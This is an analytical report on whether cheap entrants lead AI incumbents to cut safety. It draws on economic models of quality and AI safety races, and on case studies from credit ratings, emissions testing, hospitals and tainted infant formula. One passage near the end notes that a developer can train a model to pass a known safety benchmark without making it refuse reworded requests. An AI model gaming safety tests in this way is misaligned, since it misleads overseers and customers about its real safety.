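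Akerlof noted that institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licensing counteract the lemons problem. Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that quality generally deteriorates in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum quality standard makes people better off in some cases. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A high standard also keeps out cheaper competitors, so an AI incumbent that lobbies for strict rules may have a commercial motive even if the rules are good. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is general. But under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, he found that quality is not generally too low and licensing is not always desirable, so hidden quality alone does not justify a standard.

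### The price of a good reputation

A brand name lets disappointed buyers take their business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing those buyers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty. They also assumed that buyers tell each other about bad products at no cost, so a firm caught cheating loses all its future sales of high-quality goods.

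Even with such well-informed buyers, a firm that sells at the ordinary competitive price always cheats. That price only just covers the cost of good quality, so the firm loses nothing by giving up future honest sales. It stays honest only if the price includes a premium and the future premiums are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. Let *c(q)* be the cost of making quality *q*, *c(q₀)* the cost of the minimum quality and *r* the interest rate per period. A seller who cuts quality once and then leaves the market earns *p* − *c(q₀)*. A seller who stays honest earns *p* − *c(q)* in every period, which is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times as much today. The two strategies pay equally when

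p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

The premium has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after purchase. If buyers miss the true quality with probability γ in each period, *r*/(1 − γ) replaces the interest rate *r* in the formula for the premium. In an invented example, a safe product costs 5 to make, an unsafe one costs 4, and the interest rate is 1%. If buyers always notice a cut in quality after one period, a premium of 0.01 is enough to keep the seller honest. If they notice in only one period in a hundred, the premium has to be 1, so the safe product must sell for 6.

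Suppose competition then pushes the price down to 5.50. The seller can still make a profit with the safeguard, but it now earns more by dropping it. In this model, safety can fall well before an incumbent is in financial trouble.

In Shapiro's model, an entrant has no reputation, so it must at first sell at the price of minimum quality and loses money on anything better. It recovers that loss through the premium it can charge later, which free entry does not compete away. An entrant that keeps selling minimum quality also leaves the premium intact, as long as enough buyers still want the better product. By contrast, Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, finds that when firms compete for customers, competitive pricing can eliminate the premium, and high quality with it. The danger may therefore come mainly from price cuts by firms that buyers already trust,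 which for Anthropic would mean OpenAI or Google. Kranton suggests that industry associations could sustain quality by limiting entry, setting standards and punishing members who fall short. American law mostly leaves such regulation to the government, while Europe has a stronger tradition of industries regulating themselves.

An AI company may have a reputation to protect even while it is losing money. Klein and Leffler measure the premium as the price above the costs a firm could recover by closing down. A developer cannot recover what it spent on training a model, so the margin that pays for training is part of the premium, and the developer loses it if customers leave. This deterrent weakens if the developer expects cheaper rivals to take the business within a few years. Future sales count for less, as they would at a higher interest rate, so the price needed to deter it from cutting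 safety rises while competition makes that price harder to charge.

### Separate tiers of quality

Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) assumes that buyers can see quality perfectly and that production costs nothing. In the model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, and finally set prices. Buyers have the same tastes but different incomes, and the richest has between two and four times the income of the poorest.

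If two firms choose the same quality, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. They therefore choose different qualities, one at the top of the possible range and the other some way below it, and both make a profit. When the two qualities are fairly close, the firms' revenues are

R₁ = ((b − 2a)/3)² × (u₂ − u₁)/u₁

R₂ = ((2b − a)/3)² × (u₂ − u₁)/u₂,

where *u₁* and *u₂* are the lower and higher quality, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest incomes. Both revenues grow with the gap in quality. For illustration, let incomes run from 1 to 3 and let the qualities be 1.5 and 2, with buying nothing counted as 1. The lower firm earns 0.037 and the higher firm 0.69. If the better product improves to 2.5, their revenues rise to 0.074 and 1.11. The lower firm's revenue has doubled although its own product is the same, because the firms now compete less fiercely on price.

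If buyers can see and value safety, this model predicts that an incumbent facing a cheap entrant will keep or raise its standard, since lowering it towards the entrant's would start a price war. The prediction that only two firms survive is less useful because it depends on a narrow range of incomes. Shaked and Sutton note that more firms can survive when incomes vary more, as the budgets of AI buyers do.

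Average safety can still fall through a composition effect. In an invented example, the incumbent's product fails a safety test 5% of the time and the entrant's fails 50% of the time. If the entrant's share of use rises from 10% to 40%, the average failure rate rises from

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

to

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%.

Even if the incumbent's failure rate fell to zero, the average would still be 20%. To bring the average back to 9.5% with the same market shares, the entrant would have to cut its failure rate from 50% to about 16%.

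Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a legal minimum for quality can affect even firms that already exceed it. In the model, the minimum forces cheaper sellers to improve, which narrows the quality gap with better sellers and intensifies price competition. The better sellers then raise their own quality, but they cannot fully restore the gap, so prices fall relative to quality and every consumer ends up better off. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when high quality also benefits people other than the buyer, and gives safety products as the example.

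Whether a minimum quality standard benefits consumers depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard reduces total welfare if firms choose quantities rather than prices. In Mario Pezzino's model of three firms that choose quantities, a standard raised average quality but reduced total domestic welfare when all three were domestic, a result that may reverse when foreign firms can enter. Quantity competition arguably better describes companies that must build data centres years ahead. If so, the case for a minimum AI standard would have to rest on the harm it prevents, since consumers may not gain from it otherwise.

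### Matching a cheap rival and undercutting an equal one

An incumbent gains by cutting safety only if the saving is large enough to change what customers do. In another invented example, an incumbent's cost per unit is 5, including 1 for safety, and a cheap entrant's is 1. If the incumbent drops safety altogether, its cost is still 4, so it cannot match the entrant's price, and it has lost something that might have set it apart.

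In another case, the competitor is equally good and also has a unit cost of 5, including 1 for safety. If buyers do not notice or mind the loss of safeguards, an incumbent that drops them can charge 4.90, take the whole market and earn 0.90 a unit. The rival's best response is to drop safety too, and the price falls towards 4, leaving both firms without safeguards and again earning almost nothing.

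Cutting safety can still help the incumbent compete with the cheap entrant, because buyers weigh the difference in price against the difference in quality. If the entrant charges 1 and the incumbent lowers its price from 5 to 4 by dropping safety, it keeps the customers who would pay between 3 and 4 extra for its product. Few customers may fall in that range, and dropping safety from a real AI model may save much less than the fifth of the cost assumed here. Such a saving would do little to close the gap between the prices of Fable 5.2 and V4.1 Flash.

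Safety testing also takes time. An extra month of it adds little to the cost of answering a request, but it postpones the launch. If AT&T's estimate of the lag is right, an incumbent can test for that extra month and still launch well before the open models. But if a rival is equally advanced, the delay could let the rival launch first. When the leading developers compete with each other, the main disadvantage of safety testing may therefore be the delay rather than the higher unit cost.

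### Safety races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which caution slows a team down. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

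In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

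s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger μ, meaning that skill counts for more than risk-taking, increases it.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting some illustrative values into the three formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

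| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, μ = 4, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception in the table occurs because teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, and with five teams the winner is less likely to have low capability. Information usually increases the danger too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

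When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team (or full safety, if the lead is large enough). A third team far behind them does not change this level. The model does not include prices, but this result agrees with disruption theory, in which leaders also have reason to rush mainly when a rival comes close to the frontier.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this work with an economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

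*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs passing through a dangerous period of rapid AI progress. The period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power they use for research. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common limit. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, reduces the probability only to 53.6%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

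These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs face that much pressure. It also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so a cheap entrant that took half of Anthropic's routine business would not change Anthropic's behaviour in the model.

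Restraint can also be in a firm's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while the safe level of capability rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm goes above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning. When the risk is high, the leading firm prefers to pause until safety catches up, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

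Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. This seems to contradict the earlier result that information about rivals is dangerous because the two models differ in timing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and secrecy lets one firm build a larger lead before the other finds out. AI companies release products repeatedly and react to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether these companies should disclose what they have built.

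Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either deploy a possibly unsafe product immediately or test it first. The first to deploy wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But if the two products are likely to share the same flaws and testing is imprecise, each firm may instead wait to learn from the other's experience, even when their joint profits would be highest if both deployed.

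Most of these models concern rivals of similar standing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate. That assumption fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits Anthropic and a discount supplier. A developer that has lost its lead may also behave worse than one defending it, since lagging participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more readily.

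### Harm to people who are not customers

Competition can increase spending on safety when the businesses that use an AI model bear the harm from its errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice can lose its agency money or damage its reputation. An agency that prevents such errors lowers its own costs and takes sales from its competitors, so the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may spend too little, because it collects only part of what its customers gain. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that rival open-weight models change the fees the provider can charge, but not how much anyone invests in safety. The model excludes catastrophic risks, and the incentive works only because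 the business that deploys the AI bears the losses from its accidents.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 per customer and prevents an expected harm of 0.2 to the customer and 10 to other people (the numbers are again invented). It is clearly worth having, but a customer who cares only about their own risk will pay at most 0.2 for it, so a competitor that leaves it out can charge less and win the business. Better information would solve Akerlof's problem but may make this one worse, because customers who learn exactly what the safeguard does will see that they are paying mostly for other people's safety. A good reputation among customers does not protect outsiders either, because these customers have no reason to leave when other people are harmed.

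Economists call harm that falls outside a transaction an externality, and the usual remedies are regulation and liability. Choi and colleagues derive a condition for when liability would make a single firm deploy at the right time for society:

(harm the firm does not pay for) / (harm it pays for) = (benefit to consumers) / (profit).

If consumers gain twice as much as a single firm earns in profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm, which matches its share of the total benefit. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. With two firms, matching liability to benefit is no longer enough, since competition can still make them deploy too early.

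In the race models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a catastrophe also destroys the firms' own future profits, which gives them some reason for caution. The firms still ignore what other people would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of those losses into account.

Economic models of quality competition leave out buyers who want less safety. In Shaked and Sutton's model, all buyers prefer the better product and differ only in what they can pay. But attackers may prefer an AI model that refuses fewer requests, and so may people whose harmless questions are blocked. A free AI model that refuses less can attract both groups, even if the incumbent matches its price.

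The firms in these models also seek only profit, so the models cannot explain safeguards that a company pays for out of concern for people who will never be its customers. An incumbent pays for any such safeguards from profits it could otherwise have kept. A cheap entrant that takes its routine business reduces those profits, and so reduces what the incumbent can spend on the safeguards.

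## Statistical studies of entry and incumbents' standards

In economic models, competition can raise or lower safety, depending on what buyers can see and what they want. Economists have tested these predictions in markets from bond ratings to nuclear power by comparing places or periods with more and less competition. The main difficulty is that competitors do not enter markets at random. A housing boom, for instance, can attract new lenders and make every lender careless at the same time, so a simple comparison would make the new lenders look like the cause.

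### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who use it for free want it to be accurate. A strict agency therefore protects people who do not pay it, much as an AI developer does when it filters out questions about pathogens.

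Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating business until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers and acquisitions. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to test whether competition affected the two incumbents' ratings. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in transport. If competition matters, the incumbents' ratings should have changed more in real estate.

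The sample included almost 20,000 yearly company ratings from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its financial accounts, the estimate fell to one company in nine and was only weakly significant. The estimate for individual bonds was about one in 17. Companies with more debt, which gain more from a good rating, saw larger increases.

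Becker and Milbourn also checked how well ratings predicted defaults. Where Fitch's share was low (13%), companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer, investment-grade ratings. The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch's share was high (31%).

The regression coefficients behind these ratios imply that the default rate rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% for investment-grade companies and fell from about 2.4% to 1.0% for speculative ones. Ratings were therefore less informative where Fitch was strong, but inflated grades cannot be the whole reason. If the agencies had merely moved the best speculative companies up to investment grade, both rates should have risen, because those companies were riskier than existing investment-grade companies and safer than the remaining speculative ones. These estimates rest on fewer than 200 defaults.

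Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its share and an industry's borrowing or profitability. They also replaced Fitch's actual share in each year *t* with a projection from its 1995 level:

F(t) = F(1995) + (t − 1995)/11 × (0.353 − F(1995)).

The projection moves Fitch's share in every industry in a straight line to about 35% in 2006. An industry that started at 5% would reach 19% by 2000, and one that started at 30% would reach 32%. Events in a particular industry after 1995 can't affect its projection. The estimated effect grew to an average of about half a step per rating, though Becker and Milbourn advise against relying on its size. The method still fails if ratings were going to rise anyway in the industries where Fitch started small.

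Differences between industries seem to matter a great deal. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for industry effects that researchers cannot observe directly. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not lead to inflated ratings. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) calls the American evidence inconclusive and puzzling, partly because agencies had been getting stricter with American companies for decades.

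Hung and colleagues found a better test in Japan. In 2007 the US securities regulator officially recognized a local agency, the Japan Credit Rating Agency, because of an American law passed the year before, so the timing had nothing to do with how S&P and Moody's were rating Japanese companies. Both lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to those of companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. This supports Becker and Milbourn's conclusion, but the evidence comes from one event in one country, and the global financial crisis began soon afterwards.

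Stricter ratings are not always more accurate. Hung and colleagues also examined S&P's ratings in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. Ratings of comparable American companies fell by 2.6 steps over the period, while defaults in the United States declined. They attribute the strictness to the incumbents' growing market power, which gave them more reputation to protect. But some of it was probably excessive caution, and companies with unexpectedly low ratings later borrowed less. Similarly, a drop in an AI filter's refusals could reflect either weaker safety standards or less excessive caution.

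The entrant's standard also affects the outcome. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so the incumbents may have been distinguishing themselves from it, as Shaked and Sutton's model of separate quality tiers would predict. However, the study also found that regulatory pressure weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

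Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips studied S&P's entry into insurance ratings, a market that A.M. Best had long had to itself. S&P required an insurer to be stronger than A.M. Best did for an equivalent grade. The better insurers within each of A.M. Best's grades had reason to pay for an S&P rating because it set them apart from weaker companies with the same grade. Becker and Milbourn note that the content of ratings improved, but that this conclusion depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. The study is better evidence of what a strict entrant adds to a market than of whether the incumbent changed.

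### Emissions tests

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Failing a car protects the public from its exhaust but annoys the customer. The state sets the test fee, so garages cannot compete on price. They make much of their money from servicing and repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, and adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in 80 failures became a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass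 rate kept rising until there were about six competitors.

Several comparisons suggest cheating, although pass rates do not measure it directly. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

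The most informative comparison is between older and newer cars, which were inspected under different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks to incomplete. Inspectors could pass a car from 2000 or earlier with two incomplete self-checks, but a newer car with only one, so older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and did not change the pass rate of newer cars.

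Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. But their study is the most convincing of those that find a decline, because busy districts or better-kept cars would not explain why the effect stops at the 2001 model year.

The study also compared incumbents with new garages, which had been testing for a year or less. Bennett and colleagues describe the new garages as leading a "race to the bottom", because their pass rates rose by 0.29 percentage points with each competitor, compared with 0.07 for incumbents. But a new garage with no competitors nearby had a pass rate 0.96 points below an incumbent's. On these estimates, incumbents were more lenient than new garages unless they had at least five competitors, and 94% of garages had four or fewer.

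### Mortgages and factory injuries

Lenders relaxed their standards in the years before the American subprime mortgage crisis, but the effect of new competitors is hard to separate from that of the credit boom. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2008), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, reported that standards declined more in areas with larger credit booms, and that the entry of large new lenders triggered declines. In a 2009 version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues made the weaker claim that new lenders contributed, a result that held after they adjusted for house prices and securitisation (packaging loans and selling them to investors).

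The abstract of the version published in 2012 emphasises demand instead. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that in areas where demand for credit grew faster, lenders rejected relatively fewer applicants and gave less weight to applicants' loan-to-income ratios. The abstract treats supply-side factors as controls, so the paper is better evidence that booms loosen standards than that entrants do.

Chinese exports to the United States are closer to the case of cheap AI models, because they put price pressure on American manufacturers. *The effects of import competition on worker health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016) used the growth of these imports from 1996 to 2007 to measure how competition affects workplace injuries. Injury rates rose in the American industries that competed with the imports, and small firms were the most exposed. In a working paper, McManus and Schaur estimated that Chinese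 import growth caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of all cases in manufacturing.

The likely explanation is that firms under competitive pressure spend less on protecting their workers. *Import penetration and workplace safety* (Translational Research Center, 2025), which introduces a later study of the same question, notes that complying with safety regulations is expensive and that earlier research links import competition to lower profits. The factories' customers do not suffer the injuries and usually never hear of them.

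However, Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found that industries with more import competition had lower rates of injury and illness and a larger proportion of safe jobs. Both studies may be right, since imports can eliminate dangerous jobs while making the jobs that remain riskier.

Suppose that half of an industry's jobs are dangerous, with 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, and half are safe, with 2. The average is 6. Imports then reduce the dangerous jobs to a quarter of the total, and firms cut spending on safety until both injury rates are 10% higher. The average becomes

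0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 2.2 = 4.4.

The industry's injury rate has fallen even though every remaining job is more dangerous, because the mix of jobs has shifted toward safer work. This shift hides the effect of changes in safety practices. McManus and Schaur reduce the problem by controlling for lasting differences between workplaces, so their study is the better guide to what firms did. Lai and colleagues describe the industry as a whole. An AI developer that loses its riskier uses to a cheap competitor could similarly report fewer incidents while weakening its safeguards.

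### Airlines and supermarkets

Southwest Airlines is a low-cost carrier with a good record of punctuality. Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon of Indiana University found in *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* (2015) that established airlines became less punctual when Southwest entered their routes, and even when it only threatened to. In the first year after entry, the proportion of the incumbents' flights that arrived at least 15 minutes late rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points, according to Dawn (2014).

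Prince and Simon suggest that the incumbents may have been cutting costs to prepare for a price war. Alternatively, the incumbents may have stopped competing for the passengers who cared most about punctuality, because Southwest already served them well. The second explanation would make the result less worrying for AI safety, since the usual concern is not about cheaper entrants that also have better safeguards. Flight delays are also inconvenient but not necessarily dangerous.

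Established airlines have improved other parts of their service in response to low-cost carriers. *Product Quality Choices and Competition* (2019) found that they put fewer seats in the same space and offered more first-class and business-class seating. Their response to low-cost carriers other than the main one studied depended on how much their markets overlapped. A roomier cabin is easy to advertise and attracts passengers willing to pay more, so these airlines appear to have concentrated on those customers, as Christensen's theory predicts. The same incumbent can apparently raise one kind of quality and lower another, which is a reason to measure an AI developer's testing, refusals and monitoring separately.

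David Matsa's 2011 study of American supermarkets provides the clearest case of incumbents improving when facing a cheap entrant. Matsa found that stores ran out of products less often when they faced competition, including from Walmart. Shoppers notice an empty shelf at once and can go elsewhere next time. Bennett and colleagues caution that research on competition and stock levels is mixed, and that some studies of factories and retailers found the opposite. A full shelf also benefits only the customer, so the study does not show how supermarkets treat safeguards that protect outsiders.

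### Nuclear plants and hospitals

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, many utilities sold their nuclear plants to companies that had to earn their revenue at market prices. In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman compared these plants with those that utilities kept. She found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

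A plausible reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner who prevents faults also protects revenue. Operators also answer to a federal regulator and to the industry's own safety body. Serious accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison, so Hausman relied on lesser events. An owner might prevent the small faults that interrupt production and still spend too little on preventing a disaster that may never happen.

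England provides the sharpest contrast because its health service introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and some family doctors, and negotiated their prices. Carol Propper and co-authors found that death rates after heart attacks were higher where hospitals faced more competition, although waiting times fell. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but the government did not publish each hospital's death rate at the time. Hospitals seem to have shortened waiting times by sacrificing aspects of care that buyers could not see.

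In 2006 the government gave patients in England a choice of hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete for patients on price, so they had to offer better care. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals with many and few potential competitors before and after this reform. Death rates fell more where competition was stronger, and spending did not rise.

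Comparing the two periods does not isolate the effect of fixed prices. Patients in the 2000s also had more information than buyers had in the 1990s, and they chose for themselves instead of relying on a health authority. Each of these changes would have made it harder for a hospital to gain by neglecting quality.

The New York garages also had fixed prices, yet competition made them more lenient. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else the customer wants, which is survival for a patient and a passing test result for the owner of a polluting car. Fixing or supporting the price of AI models would therefore not be enough to protect safeguards that customers dislike, and it might encourage developers to compete by loosening them.

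### What separates the results

The settings differ in what the paying customer wanted, as well as in whether the new competition was cheaper.

| Setting | Was the new competition cheaper? | Did the paying customer want the higher standard? | What happened to the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate bond ratings | Unclear | No | Fell or did not change |
| Insurer ratings | Unclear | The stronger insurers did | Ratings became more informative |
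| New York emissions tests | No, the state set the fee | No, if their car might fail | Fell |
| US mortgages | Unclear | Mostly no | Fell, but the boom may explain it |
| US factories and Chinese imports | Yes | Mostly indifferent | Disputed |
| Airlines and low-cost carriers | Yes | Yes | Punctuality fell, cabins improved |
| Supermarkets and Walmart | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| US nuclear plants | Market prices replaced regulated ones | Mostly indifferent, but shutdowns cost the owner money | Did not fall, and rose on some measures |
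| English hospitals, negotiated prices | Hospitals could compete on price | Yes, but buyers could not see it | Fell |
| English hospitals, fixed prices | No | Yes | Rose |

Standards tended to fall where paying customers disliked them or could not see them, and to hold or rise where customers could notice a failure and leave. Stock-market analysts, like credit rating agencies, sell opinions about companies, and Becker and Milbourn point out that other researchers have found positive effects of competition among analysts. The investors who use an analyst's recommendations pay for them indirectly and can soon check short-term predictions. A rating agency, by contrast, is paid by the company it rates and may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

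An AI model's protection of a customer's own data resembles the supermarket shelf, at least once a leak is discovered. Its refusal to help with a pathogen is more like an emissions test, because it benefits other people and evidence of failure may come too late. However, few AI users want help with a weapon, whereas every driver with a failing car wants it to pass. The broader pressure on AI developers to be lenient comes from false positives, which they can reduce by making their filters more precise.

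Most of these studies concern rivalry in general rather than competition from cheaper entrants. Fitch and S&P were established agencies, the garages charged identical fees, and the hospitals belonged to the same health service. The studies are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affect one another than of how DeepSeek's low prices affect them. The nuclear plants in Hausman's study faced market prices, but not an entrant selling a cheaper version of the same product with weaker safety protections.

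Only Southwest, Walmart and the Chinese manufacturers were clearly cheap entrants, and incumbents responded differently to each. Supermarkets competing with Walmart improved, while airlines competing with Southwest improved their cabins but became less punctual. American factories competing with Chinese manufacturers seem to have become more dangerous for the workers who remained, though this finding is the most disputed. The factory case is the closest parallel to how an AI developer protects outsiders, because in both cases the harm falls on people other than the customer.

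## Industries where cheap entry lowered safety

Case histories can show how a standard fails and who lets it fail, which the statistical studies mostly cannot. Chinese infant formula, generic medicines and American e-cigarettes all combined low prices with serious lapses in safety. But established companies sold much of the contaminated milk and heparin. E-cigarettes are the only one of the three cases in which cheaper entrants clearly took customers from companies that had sought permission to sell.

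### Infant milk in China

Watering down milk lowers its protein content, so dairies check the protein. The usual test, however, measures nitrogen. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and resins, is 67% nitrogen by mass, as IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) explains, so suppliers could dilute milk, add melamine and still pass. Laboratories estimate the protein in milk by multiplying its nitrogen by about 6.4. One gram of melamine therefore registers as

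0.67 × 6.4 = 4.3 grams of protein.

The melamine entered the raw milk before factories turned the milk into powder. Companies appear to have received complaints about sick babies with discoloured urine as early as December 2007, according to *The Melamine Incident*, a review of the episode. The first child died on 1 May 2008. The public learned of the problem only on 9 September, when the *Shanghai Daily* reported that 14 infants in Gansu province had kidney stones. IRGC puts the toll at at least six deaths, 51,900 hospitalisations and an estimated 294,000 illnesses.

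The companies that sold contaminated milk powder included the best-known brands. Down To Earth's *Tainted milk* (2008) reports that Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, was the country's leading dairy company and took no action on the complaints it received in December. Inspectors then found melamine in milk powder from 21 other companies, including the large brands Mengniu and Yili (Zhao and Lim, 2008). The authorities were investigating 175 formula makers, according to Scientific American's *Again with the melamine?*, so about one in eight had sold contaminated powder.

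Leading brands sold contaminated milk too, so a composition effect, in which buyers move to less safe brands, explains little of the harm. The incumbents' own practices failed, since they relied on a test that their suppliers could cheat, and Sanlu kept selling after the complaints.

It is less clear that cheap competition caused this. With so many formula makers in the market, dairies had reason to hold down what they paid for raw milk, and farmers and middlemen had reason to dilute it. But this kind of fraud is profitable at almost any milk price if the test misses it. The weak test and Sanlu's silence explain the fraud better than price alone, although price pressure probably made it more tempting.

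This market had two advantages that AI lacks. The victims were the customers' own children, and the same rules covered every company. Neither helped, because parents could not see the hazard and the companies that first heard about it did not tell them. It took about nine months for parents to find out.

China later set a provisional limit of 1 mg of melamine per kilogram of infant formula, as *Occurrence of 5-Hydroxymethylfurfural, Acrylamide, 3-Monochloro-1,2-Propanoldiol and Melamine in Infant Formulas* records. Sanlu's products had contained up to 2,563 mg per kilogram. A new Food Safety Law took effect in June 2009, but contaminated powder reappeared on the market in 2010, according to *The Clinical Profile and Prognosis of Chinese Children with Melamine-Induced Kidney Disease*. Trust was slower to recover, and in 2013 Hong Kong limited departing travellers to two tins of formula each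 because mainland demand was causing shortages. Zhao and Lim saw the scandal as a setback to China's efforts to build its own brands.

A safety benchmark for AI can have the same weakness as the nitrogen test. A developer can train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known test without making it refuse the same questions when they are reworded. A company that builds its own product on that model may see only the good score.

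### Generic medicines

Generics, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Before selling one, a manufacturer must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it contains the same active ingredient as the original and works in the same way. Cheap copies have competed with expensive originals under this requirement for decades. According to ScienceAlert, they have saved billions of dollars and benefited countless lives, but there have been exceptional failures, some of them deadly.

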